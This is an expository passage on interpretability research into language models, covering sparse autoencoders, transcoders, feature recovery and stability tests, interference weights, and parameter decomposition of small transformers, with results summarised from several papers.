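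The analysis also worked reasonably well across many output features in three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters. For most features, estimates from the top two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's true strength on inputs where it was active. But the accuracy depended on how thoroughly the features had been learned. In one test, training the sparse autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error hardly changed.

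The main difficulty is that the method relies on sparse autoencoders, which need data. In a shallow model, the directions that score each possible answer can serve as the output features, but deeper layers have no such list. Pearce and colleagues offer a version that needs no output features. It flattens the array into a matrix with one row per output coordinate and applies the singular value decomposition, which makes the output directions orthogonal again. In the digit model, the top direction separated 1, 4 and 7, which have prominent vertical lines, from digits such as 5, which have prominent horizontal ones. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality may make some eigenvectors hard to interpret, and suggest learning a sparse dictionary from the array instead.

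All of this requires a bilinear layer, and most current language models don't have one. Their MLPs also multiply two readings, but they first pass one through a nonlinear function, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that no equivalent three-way array then exists. The survey concludes that getting a bilinear layer requires training a model from scratch, but Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinear function during 400 million tokens of further training. The loss ended at 2.217, compared with 2.168 after the same further training without the change.

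Models that are bilinear from the start may lose even less performance. In a small test by Pearce and colleagues, bilinear models matched standard gated models when given equal training time, but fell slightly short when given equal data. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) reports that transformers with both bilinear attention and bilinear MLPs perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks.

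## How do methods that use activations find more features than dimensions?

A layer that multiplies every vector by 2.5 has the same matrix whichever features the model uses, but each set of features produces different activations. If the model uses the five features of the pentagon and only one is active at a time, the activations lie along five rays from the origin, one for each feature. Three features 120° apart would give three rays, and 100 features would give 100, so a plot of the activations would show which features the model uses.

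The rays are visible only because the features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. If two neighbouring features are often active together at varying strengths, their points spread over the wedge between their rays. If all five are always active, the points form a single cloud.

### Principal components and probes

A method that uses activations can still miss the rays. Principal component analysis finds the main directions of variance in the activations, which Staats and colleagues compared with singular directions. These principal directions are orthogonal, so GPT-2 small has at most 768 of them at any layer. The analysis uses only the covariance, which records how pairs of coordinates vary together, and not the rest of the data's shape. If the pentagon's five features are equally common and equally strong, it therefore returns an arbitrary pair of axes, as the singular value decomposition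 does.

Linear probes can find more features than the activations have dimensions. To find a feature such as French text, researchers label texts as French or not French, then fit a probe to find the direction that best separates the two groups' activations. They fit each probe separately, so they can have as many directions as they have labels, and the directions don't have to be orthogonal. But probes can't discover features that nobody has thought of, because someone has to label examples of each feature first.

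A probe's direction can also differ from the direction along which the model writes the feature. If features are independent, a least-squares probe's direction is the feature's direction multiplied by the inverse covariance of the activations. This multiplication turns the probe away from competing features, much as happens in the QK matrices that Franco and colleagues studied.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

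A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for overlapping directions without labels. It takes an activation h, describes it as a list of strengths z, and tries to rebuild it:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, where σ is a nonlinear function such as a ReLU. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each column of W_dec by its strength and adds up the results. The two b's are offsets. Researchers call each entry of z a latent and interpret its column of W_dec as the direction of a feature. In the classic version, training minimises the average of

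‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, called the L1 penalty, favours descriptions that use few latents at low strengths, and λ sets the balance between them. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the strengths. The L1 penalty also makes every active latent's strength too low, so many newer SAEs drop it and keep only the k strongest latents for each input, a rule called TopK.

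These equations don't limit the number of latents, m, or require the columns of W_dec to be orthogonal. W_dec still has a rank of at most d, the dimension of h, so it has at most d singular directions with nonzero singular values. But the proposed features are its m columns, and the encoder selects a different small set of them for each input.

Without the sparsity term, accurate reconstruction would be little evidence that the latents match the features. Four latents, one in each direction along the two coordinate axes, could reconstruct every point in the pentagon's plane perfectly. But when one feature is active at strength 1, the strengths of those four latents must add up to 1.26 on average, compared with 1 for five latents that match the features, so the L1 penalty favours the five matching latents.

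A transcoder applies the same idea to what a layer does. It takes the input x of an MLP and tries to reproduce the MLP's output y:

ŷ = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Each latent reads from one direction and writes to another, like a pair of singular directions, but the number of these pairs can exceed the rank of any matrix in the layer.

### When sparsity identifies the features

If at most k features are active at once, there is only one way to write each activation as a combination of at most k features, provided that every set of 2k features is linearly independent, meaning that no feature in the set is a combination of the others. If there were two ways, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k features that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. Random directions in d dimensions satisfy this condition as long as 2k is at most d, so with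 24,576 random features in 768 dimensions, up to 384 could be active at once.

An SAE must also find the directions. All the activations with the same k active features lie in the k-dimensional subspace that those features span. If two such subspaces have one feature in common, they meet only along that feature's line. So one can, in principle, locate every feature by finding these subspaces and looking at where they meet. A standard result in sparse coding makes this precise. Any dictionary of the right size that describes every activation with at most k directions must consist of the true features, up to their order and scale, if:

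- at most k features are active at a time, and every 2k features are linearly independent;
- the data contain many activations for every combination of k features, although fewer combinations can be enough;
- the strengths vary freely and there is no noise.

This guarantees that the right answer is unique, but not that training will find it. Guarantees for practical methods are much narrower. Even if the directions are known, minimizing the L1 penalty is guaranteed to recover the right strengths only when k is below (1 + 1/m)/2, where m is now the coherence. The 24,576 random features have a coherence of about 0.21, so this guarantee covers at most two active features at a time.

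Guarantees of recovering the true features also depend on assumptions about the data that are hard to check in a real model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports a synthetic test of a method that sets targets for how often groups of latents should be active. The method recovered all 128 true features when the targets covered the features' real frequencies, but only 3.9% of them when the targets did not.

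### Tests with known features

The clearest tests of recovery use artificial data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct numbers of total and active latents, which nobody could do for a real model.

When all features were equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9% of them, with 20 active at a time. The L1 guarantee would cover only one active feature at a time, because the largest overlap among so many random directions is about 0.5, so this result shows how pessimistic such guarantees are. The other three types recovered almost none of the features, though they still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. One of them, BatchTopK, which shares out the active latents over a batch of inputs, matched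 only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Even 7% is 224 features, more than twice as many as an orthogonal set could contain in a space of 100 dimensions. So SAEs can find more features than there are singular directions, but good reconstruction doesn't show that they have found most of the features.

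*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tended to occur together, and 10,880 of the 16,384 formed hierarchies, in which a feature such as "dog" can be active only if "animal" is active too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs 4,096 latents because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

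They used F1 to score each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best. F1 combines how often the feature is present when the latent is active with how often the latent is active when the feature is present. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. A single linear direction is therefore enough to detect almost all of these features reliably, but SAEs, which are trained without labels, don't find these directions as well.

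The score of 0.88 can't be compared directly with the 7–9% recovery in the other test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how good each latent is, while Korznikov and colleagues measured how many features have a good latent. With 4,096 latents, at most a quarter of the 16,384 features could have their own latent.

*SynthSAEBench* also shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations better while recovering features worse. One type of SAE selects its latents one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. It had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. As the features became more crowded, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse, apparently because it had learned to exploit the overlaps between features.

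Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made their artificial features directions, so they reasonably conclude that SAEs need better designs, not that the idea of features as directions is wrong. For the same reason, a test of this kind can't show whether real features are directions. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a realistic test should have, or how correlated they should be.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used a more realistic model, a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active for any token. The neurons' output vectors form a known overcomplete dictionary in the 256-dimensional residual stream. They compared each neuron's output vector with the closest direction in an SAE and in a transcoder, both with the same numbers of total and active latents as the MLP has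 neurons. The average cosine was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder, while random directions would give about 0.23.

This is good evidence that a layer's input helps to identify the features in its output. But the test suits the transcoder unusually well, because the MLP in this model has exactly the form of a TopK transcoder. Even with this advantage, an average of 0.709 means only about half of a typical vector's squared length lies along its match.

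### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs trained from different random starts often learn different dictionaries. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their features. The dictionaries should be the same if SAEs found the model's true features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

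In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights, to see which features fail to return. They counted two latents as the same if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. The table shows the shares of stable latents (those that returned in at least 95% of the other runs) and unstable latents (those that returned in at most 5%).

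| Type of SAE | Latents active at a time | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Unstable latents were active less often than stable ones. Removing a number of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Even after more training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents were still unstable. Many unstable latents responded to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

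Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents are mostly different choices of axes for the same part of activation space. To show how this could happen, they placed 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a single plane in a 32-dimensional space, with eight features active at a time. The ordinary features returned almost every time, but those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the condition for a unique answer fails, and SAEs can find the plane but not the features within it.

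In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run spanned roughly the same subspace as those of another. But this subspace has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so it is much less specific than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their explanation may not apply to every unstable latent.

Instability between runs can be partly remedied. One approach pooled the latents of several runs and built a new SAE from those that returned most often. After brief further training, its reconstruction was almost as good as usual. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change to the training procedure also raises agreement between runs, in a test on Gemma 2 2B. SAEs with an L1 penalty are the most stable in the table, but this doesn't show that they recover the true features, because a method can make the same mistake in every run.

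### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity term itself causes some mistakes. Suppose that "animal" and "dog" are orthogonal features and that both are active at strength 1 whenever a text mentions a dog. If an SAE has a latent for each feature, the two latents' strengths add up to 2. If the "dog" latent instead points along the sum of the two features, it can reconstruct the activation alone, with a strength of 1.41. The reconstruction is equally perfect and the penalty is lower, but the "dog" latent has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true "dog" direction, and the "animal" latent is inactive for dogs.

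Researchers call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. It makes latents unreliable as detectors, since someone monitoring the "animal" latent would miss every dog. The data also don't meet the conditions for recovery, because "dog" never occurs without "animal". *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports that in earlier work on language models, changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

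Splitting occurs when several latents divide up a concept that we might expect one latent to represent. A small dictionary might have one latent for musical instruments, while a larger one might have a latent for each instrument. Both could be useful descriptions, as in the cluster of ten instruments, where the average and the individual features are both real properties of the data. But the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so we can't infer how many features the model has from the number of latents.

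Bal found that a latent can also match a feature's direction without ever being active when the feature is present. He trained SAEs on a toy model that stores 22 features in eight dimensions, and counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine with some latent was at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matching latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a badly trained one. One cause is that the toy model stores some features in opposite directions. A latent for one feature then also counts as a match for its opposite, even though the latent can't take the negative values needed to represent it. Ignoring signs makes sense for singular directions, whose signs are arbitrary, but not for latents.

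### Interpretable latents from random networks

A common argument for SAEs is that their latents are easy to interpret. The usual test, which Cho and colleagues used for singular directions, scores automatic descriptions by how well they predict activations. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, reports that SAE latents scored significantly higher than principal components or single neurons.

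But SAEs can get high scores even on untrained models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights. The scores were often similar, especially for the larger models. They fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

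The likely reason is that text is already sparse. A random network still gives each word a fairly consistent vector, and a latent that detects a single word is easy to describe. In the random models, latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the average score doesn't show whether SAEs find anything the model has learned.

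Other measures do differ between trained and random models. *SAEBench* found that SAEs trained on Pythia-1B did better on most tests than SAEs trained on a random version of the model, particularly when single latents had to detect known concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most of the stability disappeared in a random GPT-2, although the descriptions could still score well.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They froze those parts at their random starting values and trained the rest on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents.

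| Version | Variance explained | Detecting concepts with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version whose decoder stayed near its random start also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues say these baselines match trained SAEs. They call the result a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

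This comparison is weaker than it looks, because this decoder can still learn a good deal about the features. "Near" means that each direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that value. The best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. With the decoder frozen, reconstruction and editing become much worse, and only concept detection stays close to the trained result. The detection test seems too easy, because with so many latents, some will match a concept by chance.

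Korznikov and colleagues also found that decoder directions moved little during early training, when reconstruction improved most. They suggest that SAEs may learn to use nearly random directions well. That is hard to reconcile with the stable latents in GPT-2. Two random directions in 768 dimensions almost never have a cosine as high as 0.7, so the half of the latents that return in nearly every run must have moved a long way towards something in the activations. Both findings may be right, because the two experiments used different models and sizes of SAE.

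### Reading the weights through a dictionary

If a dictionary contained exactly the right features, one could use the weights to calculate how strongly each earlier feature directly affects each later one. If the earlier feature writes along o and the later one reads along r, their direct connection has strength r·o, called a virtual weight. With 4,096 features on each side, there are 16.8 million virtual weights. But if they all pass through a residual stream of 256 dimensions, the table of virtual weights has rank at most 256. The model can't set all the entries independently, so some will be large only because the directions overlap.

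In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They define these as weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They described the model's MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied the matrices along every path between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

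For example, the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. A bad dictionary can't explain this, because the path runs directly from input tokens to output tokens, and both are known exactly.

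Turner and colleagues used two measures of how much a weight matters. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness is how much the prediction error rises when they remove it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is larger than the most effective weights from "IN" but about 1,000 times less effective. The researchers then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the model's loss, or average prediction error, which was 3.38 nats before any were removed.

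| Virtual weights kept | Number kept (arithmetic) | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage, so size is a poor guide to importance. The most effective weights were nearly always helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

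Even the smallest set in the table has 17 times as many weights as the model has parameters. Keeping only 1%, which is close to the original number, seriously damaged the model. A better measure of importance might not help much either. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Just 2.4% of the weights provided 90% of the total helpfulness, but reaching 99% took 13.6%. Turner and colleagues suspect that the answer is a different set of units in which the same computation needs fewer connections. They also note that some of their transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things, so part of the density may come from an imperfect dictionary.

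Even when none of the virtual weights is interference, the largest ones can mislead about what makes a feature active. One feature is active on newlines in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. The direct path and the attention path both carry information about position, and their contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant total. The newline token's own weight is small, but it matters because other whitespace tokens have strongly negative weights, which stop the feature from becoming active on them when the surrounding text looks like code.

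The largest weights do sometimes show what a feature does, as with one that detects Chinese text and promotes Chinese characters. But Turner and colleagues had to run the model on about 537 million tokens to tell when this was true, even though they already had the weights and a dictionary.

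## Can the weights be split into more parts than the rank?

Parameter decomposition needs no dictionary of features and splits the weights themselves. In its current form, it writes each matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

Unlike the terms of the singular value decomposition, these parts need not be orthogonal, and their number C can exceed the matrix's rank. Infinitely many sums of this kind exist, so the method uses data to look for one in which the model gives nearly the same output on any one input using only a few of the parts.

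### Splitting a toy model into columns

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues show what such parts can look like. The input x lists the strengths of the features, and the network calculates

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where b is a list of offsets. Suppose that W has two rows and five columns, and that the columns are the pentagon's directions A to E. If only B is present, multiplying W by x picks out column B and ignores the other four. The natural parts are therefore five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Each has rank 1, and they add up to W, which has rank 2.

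The singular value decomposition of W has only two terms. For the pentagon, their output directions are arbitrary, and if we choose the coordinate axes, the terms are:

| Term | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59, −0.95 |

Without the second term, B's vector would point along A, and without the first it would be 18° off. So B needs both terms, as do C, D and E, but each of these features needs only one column. With 40 features in ten dimensions, a typical feature would need all ten singular terms but only one column.

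The model uses W again as Wᵀ, which takes the dot product of the compressed vector with each of the five directions. When only B is present, the offsets and the ReLU remove its interference with A and C, so removing columns A and C makes no difference. Parts can overlap and still be removable if a later nonlinearity removes their interference.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tested whether their method finds the columns. They allowed 20 parts for the smaller model. Five came to match the columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

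| Model | Highest possible rank | True parts | Mean cosine with the best match | Mean length relative to the true part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 2 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 10 | 40 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

They then inserted an identity matrix between W and Wᵀ, which leaves the network's function unchanged. All the features pass through this matrix, but the method split it into only two parts in the smaller model and ten in the larger one. To see why, suppose we split the 2 × 2 identity into five parts, one for each feature, each equal to 0.4 times fᵢfᵢᵀ. When A is present, its part passes on only 0.4 of it, and the other four parts have to supply the rest. Every input then needs all five parts, even though two parts would be enough with a different split.

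Parameter decomposition therefore looks for separate steps in a computation and doesn't list the features that a layer merely passes on.

### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey followed with the stochastic version in June. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced the adversarial version. All three minimise a sum of penalties. In the table, θ is all the model's weights, P_c is a part that covers the whole network, and D is the difference between the changed model's outputs and the original model's.

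| Requirement | Attribution-based | Stochastic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts add up to the weights | ‖θ − ΣP_c‖² | ‖W − Σu_cv_cᵀ‖² | the same, with any remainder Δ kept as an extra part |
| Each input needs few parts | use only the k parts with the highest attributions | Σ g_cᵖ | Σ g_cᵖ |
| The output stays the same | D with only those k parts | D with the other parts at random strengths | D with random and with worst-case strengths |
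| Each part is simple | penalty on the part's singular values | rank 1 by construction | rank 1, plus a penalty on frequent use |

An attribution uses gradients to estimate how much a part affects the output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey point out that these estimates are often poor. The first version also works only for a narrow range of k, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. It made the parts about 10% too short in the toy models and failed on those that contained the identity matrix.

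Memory was another obstacle, because each part was as large as the whole network. For the language model discussed below, 38,912 parts of that kind would require storing about 1.1 trillion numbers. Storing that many rank-1 parts takes about 121 million (both figures calculated from the matrix sizes).

The stochastic version replaces attributions with a learned prediction. For each input, training works as follows:

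1. A small network predicts the importance g of each part, between 0 and 1.
2. The method multiplies each part by a strength m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The model runs with these altered weights, and the method compares its output with the original output.
4. Training adjusts the parts and the predictions to reduce the total penalty.

A part with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with importance 0 gets a random strength from 0 to 1. If the output stays the same for all the random strengths, then the output on that input doesn't depend on the unimportant parts. Predicting an importance of 1 for every part would always pass this test, so the penalty Σ g_cᵖ pushes the predictions down.

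Random strengths make the test stricter than deleting every unimportant part. Suppose two parts have opposite effects on the output. Deleting both does no harm, but deleting only one does, so the method has to count both as important.

Random draws may still miss the most damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use gradients to search for the strengths that change the output most, within the range that the importance predictions allow. Their total penalty is

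L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅‖Δ‖²

where the β's set the weights of the penalties.

Some parts in their decompositions seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the reading along v was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. A single rank-1 part can do both, and the importance penalty gives no reason to split it. The new frequency penalty adds a term proportional to s log₂(1 + s) for each part, where s is the part's total importance over a batch of text. Before scaling, one part that is fully important on 100 tokens adds 666, while two parts that are each fully important on 50 tokens add 567 in total, so separating the jobs lowers the penalty.

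*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) describes a related method for finding directions in weight space. The method reconstructs the gradient for each input from a few of these directions, so the directions don't have to add up to the model's weights.

### The dispute over compressed computation

Another standard toy model seems to compute more functions than it has neurons. It has 100 inputs and one MLP with 50 neurons, and its target for each input is x + ReLU(x). The trained network spreads each function over several neurons, which works better than giving each neuron one input and leaving 50 inputs without a ReLU.

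Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey found 100 parts in the MLP's input matrix, whose rank is at most 50. Each part handled one input, using the same neurons as the original network. The output matrix split into 50 parts that were nearly always active together, so they treated it as a single block. The attribution-based version had split this matrix into about 100 parts, and they blame a poor choice of k for that result. But the stochastic version also produces roughly one output part per input if its importance penalty is too strong. Researchers can recognise the wrong setting in a toy model because they roughly know the right answer.

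It is also disputed what the network does. Bhagat, Molas Medina, Giglemiani and Heimersheim argued in a 2025 post that this toy model is probably not an example of computation in superposition. (That would mean calculating many functions at once on shared neurons.)

One possible reason is that the MLP could reduce its error by cancelling part of the interference between inputs, without calculating any more ReLUs. The inputs enter a 1,000-dimensional stream along fixed random directions, and the network reads its outputs along the same directions. Two of these directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so each active input leaks slightly into 99 other outputs. If the input strengths are spread evenly between −1 and 1, these leaks add a squared error of about 0.033 per active input. Leaving half the inputs without a ReLU adds about 0.083 on average.

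Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey refer readers to the post, but say that their results seem to fit a theory of computation in superposition that was unpublished at the time. If the post is right, the 100 parts still describe how the trained network uses its neurons for each input. But they would be much like the columns of the previous example, and would provide weaker evidence that the method can separate 100 calculations on 50 neurons.

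### Splitting a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 rank-1 parts, leaving out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and a typical token needed 205 of them.

The table shows how well the parts reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it had the same loss as the reproduction.

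| Weights used | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random permitted strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

So the parts add up to nearly the original model, but the 205 parts used per token leave out a good deal of it. Bushnaq and colleagues note that an SAE with 16 million latents scored 10% when it replaced one layer of GPT-4, whereas their parts replace all the layers. This is encouraging, but the two models are so different that the comparison is weak evidence.

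The worst-case tests, which search for damaging strengths for the supposedly unimportant parts, are less reassuring. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so changing only these parts can make the model far worse than random guessing.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their parts with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. With the usual training for each method, their parts increased the loss less for a given number of active units, under three ways of counting them. But they had trained the parts to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce individual layers. The advantage disappeared when they matched the training objectives. The transcoders did do worse, however, on objectives they hadn't been trained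 for.

To test whether the parts were interpretable, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The parts scored about as well as standard transcoders once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### Parts in use against rank

Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so the singular value decomposition would give at most 18,432 terms in total. The number of parts in use is only 54% of that maximum.

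| Layer | Parts allowed | Parts in use | Highest possible total rank | Parts needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 4,608 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 4,608 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 4,608 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 4,608 | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 18,432 | 205.0 |

In layer 1, Bushnaq and colleagues found 15 parts in use in the query matrix, 48 in the key matrix, 226 in the value matrix and 97 in the output matrix. If these counts use the same threshold as the table, the remaining 462 are in the two MLP matrices, and no matrix in this layer has more parts in use than its rank. Each matrix then has enough singular directions for its parts, but the directions could still fail to match the parts because the parts overlap.

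Layers 0 and 3 may be different. If their attention matrices have about 386 parts in use, as in layer 1, their two MLP matrices have more than 3,000 between them, about twice their combined rank of 1,536. For both MLP matrices to stay within their rank, the attention matrices would need over 1,900 parts in use, five times as many as in layer 1. So I would guess that the rank limit matters for some MLP matrices, but the layer totals don't prove it.

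The limit may also matter for single heads. The value matrix in these counts combines six heads, each with a rank of at most 128. Most attention parts seem to have weight in several heads, so a single head could use well over 128 of the 226 value parts. But its QK matrix can use at most 15 query parts, far below the limit.

Allowing more parts doesn't seem to raise these low counts. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many, and the number in use hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, kept splitting their latents as they were made larger. Parameter decomposition discourages such splitting because the output should stay about the same when parts judged unimportant for an input are restored at any strength. If several parts were narrow versions of the same step, restoring them would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction.

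The counts may still be too low, because the important parts alone reproduce the model only roughly, and the missing performance might depend on many rarely used parts. A low count also doesn't rule out superposition in the residual stream, because a matrix that only passes features on, such as the identity matrix, needs no more parts than its rank, even if there are thousands of features.

### Attention computations that span heads

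Splitting a whole layer's query and key matrices gives a different view of attention from decomposing each head's QK matrix. If query part i reads along qᵢ and key part j reads along kⱼ, a head's QK matrix is

the sum, over every pair of parts, of (aᵢ·bⱼ)qᵢkⱼᵀ

where aᵢ and bⱼ are what the two parts write inside that head. This model also rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so the strength of each pair depends on the distance between the tokens. A singular direction has only one partner, whereas here a query part can have several partners and play a role in several heads.

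One query part in layer 1 is important on 96.7% of tokens, and one key part on 99.8%. Their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads, and removing the query part greatly reduces attention to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that this pair makes the model attend to the previous token, a behavior that researchers usually attribute to a single head. The same query part interacts with a key part for punctuation and line breaks, mostly at longer distances.

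Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with a key part for "it" and another for "there", mainly in one head and more weakly in a second. Together they help detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", but they sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Are the parts real mechanisms?

No one has a list of a real model's true parts, so the evidence for a split comes from removing parts and checking the output. The main difficulty is deciding how strict this check needs to be. Someone could invent a separate part for every training text, each of which reproduces the model's output on that text. Keeping only the part for the current text would give a perfect score, even though the parts would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. Requiring the output to stay the same when the other parts are added back at any strength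 rules this out.

A prompt about a princess who lost her crown shows how misleading the looser test can be. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that raised this to 0.895 on their own. These parts formed two plausible paths, one carrying information about gender from "princess" and the other responding to the verb. But when the search was allowed to restore other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand the search had 150 parts and still gave 0.443.

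This concern also applies to *Beyond Components*, which found small sets of singular directions without such a search. A small set may be enough to produce an answer but leave out much of what normally stops the model from giving other answers.

The strictest test might also reject good explanations, because a search can combine the slight interference from thousands of unused parts. Goodfire, the interpretability company that led the work, accepts that these parts are somewhat involved in the output, but argues that leaving them out makes the description much shorter and rarely affects its predictions. This argument seems reasonable for combinations that only a thorough search would find. But nobody has established how much robustness is enough, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they would like more than they have.

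Editing the parts is a more practical test. *Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, a hackathon case study on the same model, argues that being able to make targeted, predictable edits to the parts is some evidence that they capture real structure. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one part, active at the start of emoticons, to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. They also admit that they picked a task for which the model had unusually clear parts.

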